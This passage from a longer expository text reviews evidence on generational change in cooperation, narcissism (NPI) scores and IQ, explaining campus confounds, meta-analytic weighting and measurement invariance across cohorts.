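Cooperation rose in both the United States and China as they became richer and more urban, the opposite of what Greenfield's work in Mexico would suggest. *The decline of cooperation, the rise of competition*, a 2015 study she co-wrote, linked social change there to less cooperation among children. A defender of her view could reply that villagers cooperate with people they know, whereas city dwellers have to cooperate with strangers, so only cooperation with acquaintances should decline. This may well be true, and it resembles Van Lange's suggestion, but researchers would need to state it before looking at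 the data from the next country.

The theory could predict either longer or shorter waiting times. More abstract thinking might help a child keep a distant reward in mind, but the greater interest in money and possessions that Greenfield associates with wealthier times might make a treat harder to resist.

So the theory has one weak success, one apparent failure and one case where its prediction is unclear. Greenfield accepts that if a purely cognitive experiment fails to replicate in its original format, the original result is probably wrong. For social behavior, though, the theory isn't yet precise enough for researchers to distinguish a real change from a failed replication.

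### What behavioral measures avoid

Observing behavior avoids a serious weakness of questionnaires, whose words can change meaning over time. In any decade, researchers can record that a player kept $10, or time how long a child waits without asking the child to interpret an item about patience. But the stakes, the rules and the participants' expectations can all change.

Prices in the United States rose about ninefold between 1956 and 2017. If experimenters kept offering similar sums, cooperating cost less in real terms, and that alone might have raised cooperation. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, had people in Japan play the Prisoner's Dilemma for several different amounts, and the same person cooperated more when the stakes were lower. However, the effect depended on how a stake compared with the others that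 the person saw, regardless of its absolute size. Most earlier studies had found no strong effect of stakes. A student in 1956 could not compare the sum on offer with one from 2017, so inflation probably explains little of the American trend. No similar check exists for the marshmallow test, where a second treat may mean less to a child who eats sweets every day.

Ethics rules are the biggest obstacle to comparing obedience across decades. Burger told participants several times that they could leave whenever they liked and still keep their $50, a point Milgram's procedure did not emphasize in the same way. These reminders make it easier to refuse, so they could account for the extra refusals in Burger's study even if people are as obedient as they were in the 1960s.

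## The dispute over rising narcissism among American students

The claim that young Americans are becoming more narcissistic rests mainly on scores from the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. Since 2008, researchers analyzing overlapping sets of students' scores have variously reported a rise, no change, a slow fall, and a rise followed by a fall. Most of the disagreement stems from which campuses supplied the scores in which years, and from differing views on how much weight the largest samples should get.

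### What the NPI measures

Raskin and Hall published the first version of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) in 1979. In the usual version, people choose one statement from each of 40 pairs. Dean's *Narcissism Epidemic?* gives one pair: "I just want to be reasonably happy" or "I want to amount to something in the eyes of the world". People get a point for each narcissistic choice, which is the second statement in this pair, so totals range from 0 to 40. American students average about 16, with a standard deviation of about 7.

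The NPI measures a trait that everyone has to some degree, and a high score is not a diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder. The inventory also combines different qualities, which researchers often divide into seven subscales: authority, self-sufficiency, superiority, vanity, exhibitionism, exploitativeness and entitlement. Two students might both score 20, one mainly by claiming to be a good leader and the other mainly by claiming to deserve special treatment, and most people would object only to the latter.

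Both sides explained their views in *Narcissism in Gen Y* (2009), a pair of essays in The Jury Expert on whether younger jurors are more narcissistic. Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan, the main early critics, argued there that a rise in the total score does not show whether students have become more entitled or merely more confident.

### The reported rise and the first reply

In *Egos Inflating Over Time* (2008), Twenge, Konrath and colleagues pooled 85 samples totaling 16,475 American students, tested between 1982 and 2006. The average narcissism score rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Students chose the narcissistic option on about 38% of the items in 1982 and 43% in 2006, a difference of two items. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in 2006 scored higher than about 63% of students in 1982.

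Only 44 of the 85 samples reported results for men and women separately, and in those any rise among men was too small to detect. Trzesniewski and Donnellan suggested that the whole trend might simply show that women at college had become more confident and assertive. That is possible, but a test on about half the samples could easily have missed a small rise among men.

Trzesniewski, Donnellan and Richard Robins published the first reply the same year. They compared students at three University of California campuses and found no rise in NPI scores between the 1980s and 2007, although a few facets changed slightly. The comparison involved 26,867 students, more than the 85 samples combined (summarized in Bownds, 2008, *Are today's young people really more narcissistic?*). Students at Berkeley and Santa Cruz chose the narcissistic option on 39% of the items between 1979 and 1985, compared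 with 38% for students at Davis in 2006.

Trzesniewski and Donnellan also examined 31 traits and attitudes in the Monitoring the Future survey of high school seniors, which has no direct measure of narcissism. They defined a meaningful change as a correlation with the year of at least 0.10, and reported none in 22 of the 31, including egotism and self-esteem. If people are spread evenly over the years, a total rise of a third of a standard deviation gives a correlation of about 0.095, which falls just below this threshold. The rise in narcissism that Twenge and colleagues reported would also fall below it, so part of the dispute is about how large a change must be to deserve attention.

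### Different campuses in different years

Twenge and Joshua Foster (2008, 2010) objected that the University of California comparison confused a difference between campuses with a change over time. The early students came from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, a 1996 sample came from Berkeley, and everyone tested from 2002 onward came from Davis. Davis students score lower on narcissism than students elsewhere, so the change of campus could hide a rise.

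*Egos deflating with the Great Recession* (Twenge, Konrath and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis, shows the size of the problem by reporting Davis separately. Davis students averaged 14.90 between 2002 and 2013. Students at other American campuses, excluding one that the analysis also treats separately, averaged 16.55 between 1982 and 2013. The gap of 1.65 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, is nearly as large as the disputed trend.

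Suppose narcissism scores rose by 1.65 points at every campus between 1982 and 2006, and Davis students always scored 1.65 points below Berkeley students. Comparing Berkeley in 1982 with Davis in 2006 would then show no change. The comparison includes no Davis students from the 1980s, so it can't show whether this happened.

Twenge and Keith Campbell added in The Jury Expert that their own analysis contained 58 samples from before 2002, while their critics had two. Fifty-eight samples are a better guide because the peculiarities of individual campuses tend to cancel out, but only if the kind of campus sampled did not change over the years. Most campuses appear only once or twice in a cross-temporal meta-analysis, so the objection to the California data applies to the original meta-analysis too, though with less force.

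Following a single campus over time is a cleaner test. Scores at Davis rose at least as fast as in the national data between 2002 and 2007, and scores at the University of South Alabama rose between the 1990s and the 2000s. But the South Alabama comparison starts from a single sample of 119 students in 1994, whose average score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The Davis series is much more precise but covers only five years. These results are good evidence of a rise in the mid-2000s but provide little evidence about the 1980s and 1990s.

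### How a few large samples removed the trend

Roberts, Edmonds and Grijalva (2010), in *It Is Developmental Me, Not Generation Me*, added the University of California samples to those of the 2008 meta-analysis. They reported that NPI scores in the combined data did not change over time.

A few very large samples can remove a trend in this way. Suppose ten campuses each supply 100 students who average 17.5, and an eleventh supplies 4,000 who average 14.9. If samples are weighted by size, the eleventh campus gets 80% of the weight and the overall average is 15.4. But if the campuses' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, random-effects weighting gives the eleventh campus only about 11% of the weight, and the overall average is 17.2.

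The combined result is arguably a correction, since the original samples averaged fewer than 200 students and a meta-analysis should change when thousands of new students are added. Twenge and Foster attributed the result to the same confound as before, because about two-thirds of the data from the 2000s now came from Davis. When they controlled for campus, the rise reappeared.

Twenge and Foster have the stronger argument. Students at one low-scoring campus made up most of the later data and none of the earlier data, and greater precision cannot correct the resulting bias. But the original meta-analysis's estimates for single years were not very precise either, because its 85 samples from 1982 to 2006 averaged only three or four per year.

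### Differences between younger and older people

Roberts and colleagues also argued that narcissism changes more with age than from one generation to the next. On their account, every generation is "Generation Me" while it is young. Older adults may believe that young people have become more narcissistic because they have forgotten what they were like at that age.

Twenge and Campbell argued for the opposite conclusion by comparing young and old people in the same year, which can't separate aging from cohort. They cited interviews with almost 35,000 Americans, in which 9% of people in their twenties but only 3% of people over 60 had ever met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. Older people have had far longer to develop the disorder, so they inferred a strong generational increase. They allowed for some forgetting, but a 65-year-old who has mellowed may remember very little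 about being arrogant at 22.

Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative here, because a person's birth year stays the same. Simply Psychology's *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span* summarizes a meta-analysis that found small to medium declines in narcissism from childhood to old age. So aging probably explains at least some of the gap between young and old.

The age gap in narcissism may be fairly small, though. Weidmann and colleagues, in *Age and gender differences in narcissism*, combined data from 270,029 people on eight questionnaires and found a correlation of −0.104 between age and narcissism. If the participants' ages had a standard deviation of 15 years, people aged 60 would score only about 0.28 standard deviations below people aged 20, a difference no bigger than the disputed rise among students. Whatever its size, an effect of aging doesn't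 show whether the students of 2006 scored higher than those of 1982.

### A rise until 2008 and a fall afterward

By 2021, Twenge's own team no longer described the trend as a continuing rise. Their updated meta-analysis covered 164 samples, with 35,095 students tested between 1982 and 2013. They left out the Davis and South Alabama samples to examine each campus separately, and fitted one line to the data up to 2008 and another to the data from 2009 onward.

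Scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations (about 1.6 points) between 1982 and 2008 and fell by 0.16 (about 1.1 points) between 2009 and 2013. Twenge and colleagues conclude that narcissism returned to the level of the 1980s and 1990s. This is possible even though the fall is smaller than the rise, because the two trend lines were fitted separately and a drop between 2008 and 2009 can make up the difference.

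They add that about 19% of students chose the narcissistic option on most of the items in 1982, 30% in 2009 and about 19% again in 2013. The increase from 19% to 30% describes roughly the same shift as an average increase of two items out of 40, though it sounds far more dramatic. When a whole bell curve moves slightly, the share of people beyond a high cutoff changes greatly. Twenge and Campbell used this argument in 2009 to explain why small average changes can matter. The point is fair for the extremes, but the percentage isn't additional evidence of a change.

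At Davis, yearly average narcissism scores, based on 58,287 students, rose from 2002 to 2008 and fell from 2009 to 2015. At South Alabama, the averages, based on 14,319 students, also rose between 1994 and 2008, though the trend just missed statistical significance, and then fell. The published coefficients for Davis, 0.92 and −0.93, are ecological correlations, here between the year and the yearly average, so they don't measure how steep the rise and fall were.

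This is stronger evidence than the meta-analysis because a change in the mix of campuses can't explain it. However, the Davis data are not a wholly independent test, because Twenge and colleagues formed their hypothesis after noticing the same rise and fall in a published graph that included the Davis students. The South Alabama data are a more independent test, but they come from only three years between 1994 and 2009.

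In the South Alabama data, scores for authority, self-sufficiency, superiority and exhibitionism fell after 2008, while scores for entitlement and exploitativeness did not change significantly at any point. If the same was true elsewhere, students became less sure of themselves but no less inclined to take advantage of other people.

### Did the recession cause the fall?

Twenge and colleagues proposed that the recession of 2007 to 2009 ended the rise. They reasoned that people can get away with being self-centered when opportunities are plentiful, while hard times lower their expectations and force them to depend on others. An earlier study had found that Americans who entered adulthood during periods of high unemployment were less narcissistic later. A second team found this link only among men.

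To test the idea, Twenge and colleagues compared average NPI scores with the unemployment rate, the share of people aged 20 to 24 who had jobs, and the Gini index of income inequality. The table gives the standardized coefficients; those in parentheses control for year.

| Data | Unemployment | Young people in work | Income inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, 1982–2013 | −0.17 (−0.21) | 0.13 (0.34) | 0.13 (0.33) |
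| Davis, 2002–2015 | −0.18 (0.10) | 0.60 (−0.05) | −0.85 (−0.84) |
| South Alabama, 1994–2016 | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.40 (0.09) | −0.88 (−1.09) |

The meta-analysis gives the theory some support, since narcissism was a little lower when unemployment was higher. At Davis, scores were higher when more young people had jobs, but this relation disappears after controlling for year, and at South Alabama it nearly disappears. Scores at both universities fell over most of the same years as youth employment, so scores and employment would correlate whatever the cause. Inequality has the strongest coefficients, but it rose almost continuously and is mostly a proxy for year. A standardized coefficient beyond −1 is a typical sign that two predictors are too closely related for their effects to be separated.

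Scores at Davis were also still falling in 2015, when they should have been recovering with the economy if hard times lower narcissism. A defender could reply that a recession has a lasting effect on people who live through it when young, and a 20-year-old student in 2015 was 14 when it ended. Testing for this cohort effect would require comparing scores with something other than the current unemployment rate. Twenge and colleagues acknowledge that something else must have lowered scores after 2013. They suggest social media, which may make people feel inferior to others, and also mention President Obama's speeches about empathy.

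The fall may also have begun much earlier. In *The narcissism epidemic is dead* (2017), Eunike Wetzel and colleagues allowed for items whose meaning had changed and estimated a decline of 0.27 standard deviations from the 1990s to the 2010s. The University of Konstanz's *Is there a narcissism epidemic?* describes a continuous decline that began in the early 1990s, well before the recession. But the campus objection applies here too, because the scores from the 1990s came from Berkeley and most of the later ones from Davis. Students at Davis may have scored lower than those at Berkeley all along, and scores within Davis rose until 2008.

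### The worldwide analysis

For their meta-analysis *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?*, Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig (2024) collected far more data than anyone before them, covering 1,105 studies of 546,225 people tested in 55 countries between 1982 and 2023. They registered their plan before looking at any data. They included any study of students or other adults that was published in English, German or Spanish and reported an overall NPI score, and they weighted the averages by sample size.

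Among American students who took the 40-item version, scores fell by 0.053 points a year, or about 2.2 points over 41 years. That is a third of a standard deviation, the same size as the rise that started the dispute. Controlling for age and sex made the fall slightly steeper. Scores also fell in Europe and in North America as a whole. In Asia and Oceania most of the slopes were negative, but some were too uncertain to count as a decline. The regional pattern agrees with an earlier study, cited in *Time Trends in Narcissism* (Stickel, 2022), that found declines in Australia and Canada. It fits less well with a meta-analysis of Korean students that reported a rise between 1999 and 2014.

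#### Why the worldwide slope is too steep

The decline for all people and countries was much steeper, at 0.159 points a year on the 40-item version. That would mean the average person became almost a full standard deviation less narcissistic in four decades. Some of the decline must come from changes in who was sampled. North America supplied 80% of the samples up to 2008 and 45% afterward, and students dropped from 79% of the samples to 46%. North Americans score higher than Asians and Europeans, and students are younger than other adults, so both changes would lower the worldwide average even if nobody's answers changed. Oberleiter and colleagues mention the regional shift as a possible reason for the steeper slope.

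Analyses that combine different versions of the NPI have another problem. Researchers converted scores from shorter versions to the 40-point scale in proportion, so that 6 points out of 16 count as 15 out of 40. This assumes that people choose the narcissistic option equally often on both versions. If the items in the 16-item version, which only appeared in 2006, attract fewer narcissistic answers, its growing popularity would look like a decline in narcissism. The figure of −0.053 for American students avoids all of these problems because it comes only from students in one country who took the same version.

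#### Does this rule out an earlier rise?

Scores could have risen before 2008 and still fallen over the whole period, so the earlier years matter most. In the American data, the slopes up to 2008 ranged from −0.012 to 0.042 points a year, depending on the version and the kind of participants. Over 26 years, that means anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.1, whereas Twenge and colleagues estimated a rise of about 1.6. Oberleiter and colleagues call the slopes up to 2008 trivial and conclude that no narcissism epidemic occurred at any point in the past four decades.

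The data contradict the rise Twenge reported less clearly than that conclusion implies. At least one of the American slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.047). If that slope was the steepest, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.083 points a year, which includes the 0.063 that Twenge and colleagues found. The Vienna team also accepted samples from any American college and reported no control for campus. Large Davis samples from the 2000s would therefore lower the later end of the trend line, as they did in the analysis by Roberts and colleagues.

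Oberleiter and colleagues also used a computer search to find years when the trend changed, allowing at most two. For American students it found one, 2017. Scores were flat until then and fell by 0.91 points a year until 2022. This counts against Twenge's account, which implies a change around 2008. But the entire dispute is over a difference of two points, so it is hard to believe that students' personalities changed enough to lower scores by more than four points in five years. The pandemic or a change in how researchers recruited students seems a more likely cause. Such a steep drop near the end of the series can also make a small change in 2008 harder to detect.

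The evidence on whether narcissism changed differently in women and men is inconsistent. The 2008 meta-analysis found a rise only among women. Stickel's thesis, an earlier version of the Vienna analysis, reports that women's scores fell while men's stayed the same. The published article repeats this in its discussion, but its results section describes smaller changes in samples with more women, which suggests the reverse. The interaction with sex was significant in only one of several analyses, so it may be a chance result.

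The subscales deserve more attention than they have received. In about 75 samples that reported them, superiority fell while entitlement and exploitativeness rose slightly. A falling total could therefore conceal an increase in these two, the least attractive parts of narcissism. Oberleiter and colleagues warn that the samples are few and unevenly spread over the years, so the pattern is only a reason to collect better data.

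### What the two sides now agree on

The Vienna study appeared in a journal issue in August 2025, and Twenge's team does not seem to have published a reply. The study has become the standard citation against the claim of a narcissism epidemic. Jordan (2026), in *We’re finally uncovering what really causes narcissism, say scientists*, cites it as showing no evidence of an increase in narcissism in the past 40 years. That is a reasonable summary of the whole period, but it leaves out the dispute over the years before 2008.

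Both sides accept that students' scores have fallen since the late 2000s and that by the mid-2010s they were no higher than in the 1980s. Both also accept that undergraduates are a select group, so even a real trend among them might not apply to all young Americans. The British Psychological Society noted in 2008 that people of all ages might have become more narcissistic together, and Twenge and colleagues agree that they cannot distinguish such a period effect from a cohort effect with their data. Researchers could test for a cohort effect by checking whether Americans born between 1980 and 1988 are still unusually narcissistic in middle age.

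Researchers still disagree about whether scores rose between 1982 and 2008 and why they fell afterward. The remaining gap on the first question is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Twenge estimates a rise of about 1.6 points, and the highest Vienna estimate is about 1.1, a difference of about half a point on a 40-item questionnaire.

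## Whether questionnaire items keep their meaning across cohorts

Average NPI scores can rise by half a point without anyone becoming more narcissistic. This would happen if students became 10 percentage points more likely to choose the narcissistic option on five of the 40 pairs of statements, perhaps because those options had come to sound less boastful.

An average score can track a change in people only if the items work the same way in every decade. This condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance, holds when people with the same level of a trait answer an item alike, whatever group they belong to. Researchers can partly test for it, but only with each person's answers to the separate items, and most studies of change over decades have used only total scores.

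### How an answer depends on the item and the person

The usual model for a person's answer to one item is

item response = intercept + loading × latent trait + error

The latent trait is the unobserved characteristic that researchers want to measure, such as narcissism. They usually set its average to 0 and measure it in standard deviations. The intercept is then the expected answer of an average person, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises for each standard deviation of the trait. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a careless mistake or a dislike of a particular word.

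Suppose people rate their agreement with an item from 1 to 5, and the item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5. Someone one standard deviation above average on the trait would typically answer 3.5, and someone two standard deviations below average would answer 2. For items with two options, like the NPI's pairs, the model instead predicts the probability of choosing the narcissistic option, but the reasoning is the same.

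The average person scores 30 on a scale of ten such items. If the intercepts of two items each rise by 0.3 in a later cohort, the average total rises to 30.6, even though no one's trait has changed. The ten loadings add up to 5, so a researcher who assumed that the items were stable would conclude that the trait had risen by 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 standard deviations. An error of this size matters because the dispute over narcissism is about changes of a third of a standard deviation or less.

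Changed items can also hide a real trend. If the trait rose by 0.12 standard deviations while two intercepts fell by 0.3, the total would stay at 30 and the researcher would report no change.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one above it in the table.

| Level | What must be the same in both cohorts | What researchers can then compare |
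|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits and the items that belong to each | Only the general structure of the questionnaire |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other characteristics, and how much people vary in it |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the amount of error in each item | The spread of raw scores, and effect sizes that depend on it |

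The ten-item example meets the metric requirement because all the loadings stayed the same, but the comparison of averages is still wrong. Claims about trends therefore need at least scalar invariance. A researcher who checks only the loadings can easily conclude that a test is nearly free of bias even though the intercepts have moved.

Strict invariance matters to anyone who divides by the standard deviation of raw scores, because that figure includes measurement error. Suppose the trait alone would give the total a standard deviation of 5 points, and the error in each of the ten items has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total is √(5² + 10 × 1²), or about 5.9. A difference of half a standard deviation in the trait moves the total by 2.5 points, so d is 0.42. If people in both groups answered more carelessly and the standard deviation of each item's error rose to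 1.5, the standard deviation of the total would be about 6.9, and the same difference in the trait would give a d of 0.36.

To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to both cohorts at once and compare versions that require more or fewer parameters to be equal across cohorts. If requiring equal intercepts makes the fit much worse, scalar invariance fails. With tens of thousands of participants, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so researchers usually also check whether a difference is large enough to matter.

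### When only some of the items have changed

Often most items pass the test and a few fail. Researchers can then fit a partial invariance model, which lets the intercepts or loadings of the changed items differ between cohorts and holds those of the other items equal. These other items, called anchors, put both cohorts on a common scale. In the example, eight items show no change, so the model estimates no change in the trait and attributes the extra 0.6 points to the other two.

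Researchers have to assume that the anchors are stable, which is the method's weak point. The answers would be the same if the trait had risen by 0.6 standard deviations, which would raise every item by 0.3, while eight of the ten intercepts had fallen by 0.3. In that case, the two items that seemed to change would be the only stable ones. Testing more people can't show which explanation is right, just as it can't separate the effects of age, period and cohort.

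Most researchers prefer the explanation in which fewer items changed meaning. This is sensible when items change for separate reasons, as when a word falls out of use, but riskier when one cultural change could affect most of the items.

If all ten intercepts rise by 0.3, the test detects no problem, because the items move exactly as they would if the trait had risen by 0.6 standard deviations. But the intercepts might have risen because people became more willing to agree with any statement, so passing the test does not show that the trait itself changed.

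### Why published averages cannot reveal a changed item

A cross-temporal meta-analysis has one average per sample, and under the model

average total = sum of intercepts + sum of loadings × average trait

A rise in the average score from 30 to 30.6 could come from two item intercepts that rose by 0.3 each, from ten that rose by 0.06 each, or from a rise of 0.12 standard deviations in the trait. The published average is 30.6 in every case, so it cannot be used to tell them apart, and more samples would only make it more precise. The same limitation applies to the 85 samples behind the original claim that narcissism rose and the 1,105 studies behind the claim that it fell.

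Many papers also report a scale's internal consistency, which measures how strongly answers to different items correlate. It can't reveal a change in an item's intercept, because adding 0.3 to everyone's answer on that item leaves its correlations with the other items unchanged. Some researchers still take a steady value as a sign that the scale works in the same way as before.

A table of averages for each item would be more useful, because it would show whether all the items rose or only two. Researchers who use a questionnaire to study something else rarely have a reason to publish such a table.

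### Narcissism items from the 1990s to the 2010s

Wetzel, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic*, were the first to test whether the NPI's items had stayed stable across cohorts. They had item-level answers from 1,166 students tested in 1992 and 1996, 33,647 tested between 2002 and 2009, and 25,412 tested between 2010 and 2015, all aged 18 to 24. They used 32 of the 40 pairs of statements because the 1992 students had not answered the other eight.

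The researchers started with a model in which every item worked the same way in all three cohorts. They then let the items that clearly didn't fit differ between cohorts, one at a time, and ignored small discrepancies. They counted a shift in an item's intercept only if it was large enough to change the chance of choosing the narcissistic option from 50% to about 60%.

For the total score, four of the 32 items failed because their intercepts had shifted. The largest shift was in the pair "I am no better or no worse than most people" and "I think I am a special person". Students of the 1990s chose the second statement more often than later students with the same overall level of narcissism. When the model treated the subscales separately, this shift was 0.55. If half of the later students at a given trait level chose the "special person" statement, about 71% of the 1990s students at that level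 would have. The phrase may have begun to sound childish, but the model can't show why an item changed.

Correcting for these items barely changed the overall result. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, narcissism fell by 0.25 standard deviations in the model that treated every item as stable and by 0.27 in the corrected model (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.33). Wetzel and colleagues estimated that the items distorted the total score by a d of at most 0.05.

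The items mattered more for the three subscales, or facets, that they identified. The table gives the change in d from the 1990s to the 2010s.

| Score | All items treated as stable | Corrected for changed items |
|---|---|---|
| Overall narcissism | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Leadership | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Vanity | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Entitlement | −0.27 | −0.28 |

The correction shrank the fall in leadership by a third and nearly doubled the fall in vanity. The vanity items had shifted in different directions. At the same trait level, students in the 1990s were more likely to call themselves special but less likely to say that they liked to display their bodies or start new fashions. Shifts like these partly cancel out in a long questionnaire, which helps explain why they affected the total score so little.

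Correcting for items that were not stable across cohorts can greatly change the estimated trend within a group of students. Among non-Asian students, vanity seemed to fall by 0.29 standard deviations when Wetzel and colleagues treated all the items as stable. After the correction, the estimated fall was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant.

The total score also may not measure a single trait. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is usually acceptable, the model with one overall trait scored 0.77 and the model with three facets scored 0.88. Both models fit well on a second index, which Wetzel and colleagues trusted more because it depends less on sample size. Even so, the facet scores probably show what changed better than the total does.

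#### Did the meaning change, or the campus?

The campus objection applies to the items as well as to the average scores. On the total score, all four changed items differed between the Berkeley students of the 1990s and the later students, who attended Davis or the University of Illinois. None differed between the 2000s and the 2010s, when most of the students in both groups attended Davis. We would expect this pattern if Berkeley students had always read these items differently or if the items had changed meaning around 2000, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

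Differences between campuses can't easily explain all the changes in how items worked, because Wetzel and colleagues also found several items that worked differently from year to year among the Davis and Illinois students. But Davis students scored 0.29 standard deviations below Illinois students in overall narcissism, a gap slightly larger than the whole decline.

The year-by-year results are weaker evidence of a decline than the comparison of cohorts. Through 2013, no year differed significantly from 1992 in overall narcissism, or by more than 0.11 standard deviations. Only 2014 and 2015 were significantly lower, by 0.17 and 0.15. A curve fitted to all the years sloped downward, but most of these comparisons do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that the decline was continuous.

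The yearly differences are also too small to add up to 0.27. Even if students in 1996 scored 0.11 above those in 1992, and students in every year from 2010 to 2013 scored 0.11 below the 1992 level, the gap between the 1990s and the 2010s would be only about 0.19. Wetzel and colleagues caution that the two analyses are not directly comparable, because the yearly one freed more items and partly different ones. This seems right, but then the size of the decline may depend on which items serve as anchors, and the closeness of 0.25 and 0.27 makes the result look more secure than it is.

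### The rise in IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports that worldwide scores rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013. The rise was about 35 points for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and 25 for crystallized intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge.

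By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 on an IQ test. That is 30 points, or two standard deviations, below the 2013 average of 100, and close to the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Half the population of 1909 is unlikely to have been so limited, so the tests have probably not measured exactly the same thing throughout.

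In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?*, published in 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested this directly. They reanalyzed five sets of data, each with an earlier and a later cohort:

- Dutch adults from the late 1960s and the late 1990s
- Estonian children from the 1930s and the 1990s
- Danish military conscripts, tested about a decade apart
- Dutch high school students, tested about a decade apart
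- younger Dutch children, tested about a decade apart

Wicherts and colleagues applied the measurement model to the subtests of intelligence tests, such as vocabulary or visual puzzles, instead of to single items. Invariance failed in all five comparisons. Scores on some subtests had risen by more or less than any change in the underlying abilities could explain, so the gains did not reflect only gains in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

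This failure is much more serious than the one in the NPI, where allowing for the changed items barely affected the total. It undermines the obvious reading of the trend, that each generation was more intelligent than the last.

*To g or Not to g* (2026) examines score gains among children aged 7 to 15 who took successive versions of the Wechsler children's test. If only general ability (*g*) had risen, each subtest's scores should have risen in proportion to its loading on *g*. The gains varied across subtests but did not follow the loadings, which suggests changes in more specific skills.

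#### Which items drifted

Later researchers have tested individual questions. In *Using Item Response Theory to Assess the Flynn Effect*, Beaujean and Osterlind (2008) examined a mathematics test and a picture vocabulary test taken by the children of people in a large American survey. Both tests contained items whose properties had changed over time.

In a preliminary analysis, Rodgers, Ang and colleagues (*Further Examination of the NLSY PIAT-Math and PPVT-R Items*) found that many of the changed vocabulary items concerned relations between people, and fewer concerned household objects or the natural environment. Children may plausibly hear some of these words more or less often than earlier children did, which would change an item's difficulty even if children learned words just as well as before.

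Items whose difficulty changes between cohorts can also create a false decline. Earlier research using older versions of the Wechsler adult test had suggested that IQ scores were falling in France. Gonthier and Grégoire examined the five subtests on which scores had dropped. About a quarter of all the items were significantly harder for recent participants than for equally able people in the publisher's original standardization sample. Scores on the other subtests were stable.

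The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is based on a small number of subtests, so its exact size means little, but outdated questions would produce this pattern. A question about someone who was famous in the 1980s gets harder every year, even if people are still as good at learning facts. Gonthier and Grégoire conclude that there is currently no evidence of an IQ decline in France.

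Researchers often measure the Flynn effect by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, but publishers revise tests heavily between versions. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* instead compares the items that the French adult versions of 1989, 1999 and 2009 had in common. Differential item functioning means that an item is harder or easier for one group than for another at the same level of ability. Repeating the same items avoids the problem of revision, but the culture around them can still change.

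### When a failed test reflects a real change

When invariance fails, a change in the latent trait can't account for the whole pattern of answers, but people may still have changed. The children who came to say that a dog and a rabbit are both mammals had learned to sort things into abstract categories, which is a real change even if it raised their scores on one subtest far more than it raised their general ability.

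In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, Fox and Mitchum (2013) go further and treat the failure as evidence about what changed. Scores have risen most on abstract tests that supposedly don't depend on culture, such as Raven's Matrices, in which people choose the figure that completes a pattern. Fox and Mitchum propose that people born more recently look for more abstract relations. For example, they might treat a square in one row and a circle in the next as equivalent because each is the only shape of its kind in its row, which someone who attends only to how the shapes look would miss.

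The theory predicts that cohorts will differ more on some items than on others, so invariance should fail in a particular way. Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, then checked the theory on two other tests, in which people continue a series of letters or words. The cohorts in this comparison were the same age, which removed a possible effect of aging, and the results supported the predictions.

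This is stronger evidence than an explanation invented after an item has failed. If items had drifted only because words or references went out of date, we would not expect the gains to depend on how abstract a relation the solver has to find. But for most questionnaires, nobody has a theory precise enough to predict which items should change. Researchers who find a shifted item usually can't tell whether people changed in some specific way or only understood the wording differently.

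### When the items pass

Passing the test doesn't prove that a change is real either. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues analyzed a reasoning test that German 15-year-olds took in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The three samples were representative of the country's students and included 19,474 people in total. In each of the 16 items, students saw three geometric figures and chose the two that continued the sequence.

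Scores fell by 0.38 standard deviations in ten years, or by 0.34 when the researchers estimated the latent trait. That is between 5.1 and 5.7 IQ points. (The published rates of 4.7 to 5.2 points per decade are slightly too low, because they treat 2012 to 2022 as 11 years.)

The items met the researchers' criterion for strict invariance, which allowed the comparative fit index to drop by up to 0.01. The index fell from 0.968 to 0.964 when they added the last restriction, that the amount of error be equal across years. This comparison tests only that restriction, because the starting model already had equal loadings and thresholds (which take the place of intercepts for right-or-wrong items). Judging by the published fit statistics, starting from a separate model for each year would give a drop of about 0.009, still just within the limit.

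Oberleiter and colleagues go too far in concluding that the fall reflects a real loss of ability and not, for instance, a change in how students took the test. Students used paper in 2012 and computers in 2018 and 2022. If working on a screen made all 16 items harder to about the same degree, the items would still pass, and the lower scores would appear in the model as lower ability.

The timing makes it a serious possibility that the change in test format contributed to the fall in the latent trait. The trait fell by 0.25 between 2012 and 2018, when the format changed, but by only 0.09 between 2018 and 2022, when it stayed the same. Ability may still have fallen, since researchers have reported similar declines in Austria, Norway and the United States. Researchers could measure the effect of format by randomly assigning students in the same year to paper or computer, much as the General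 Social Survey randomly assigned respondents to interviews or web forms in 2022.

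## How changes in who takes part can create or hide a trend

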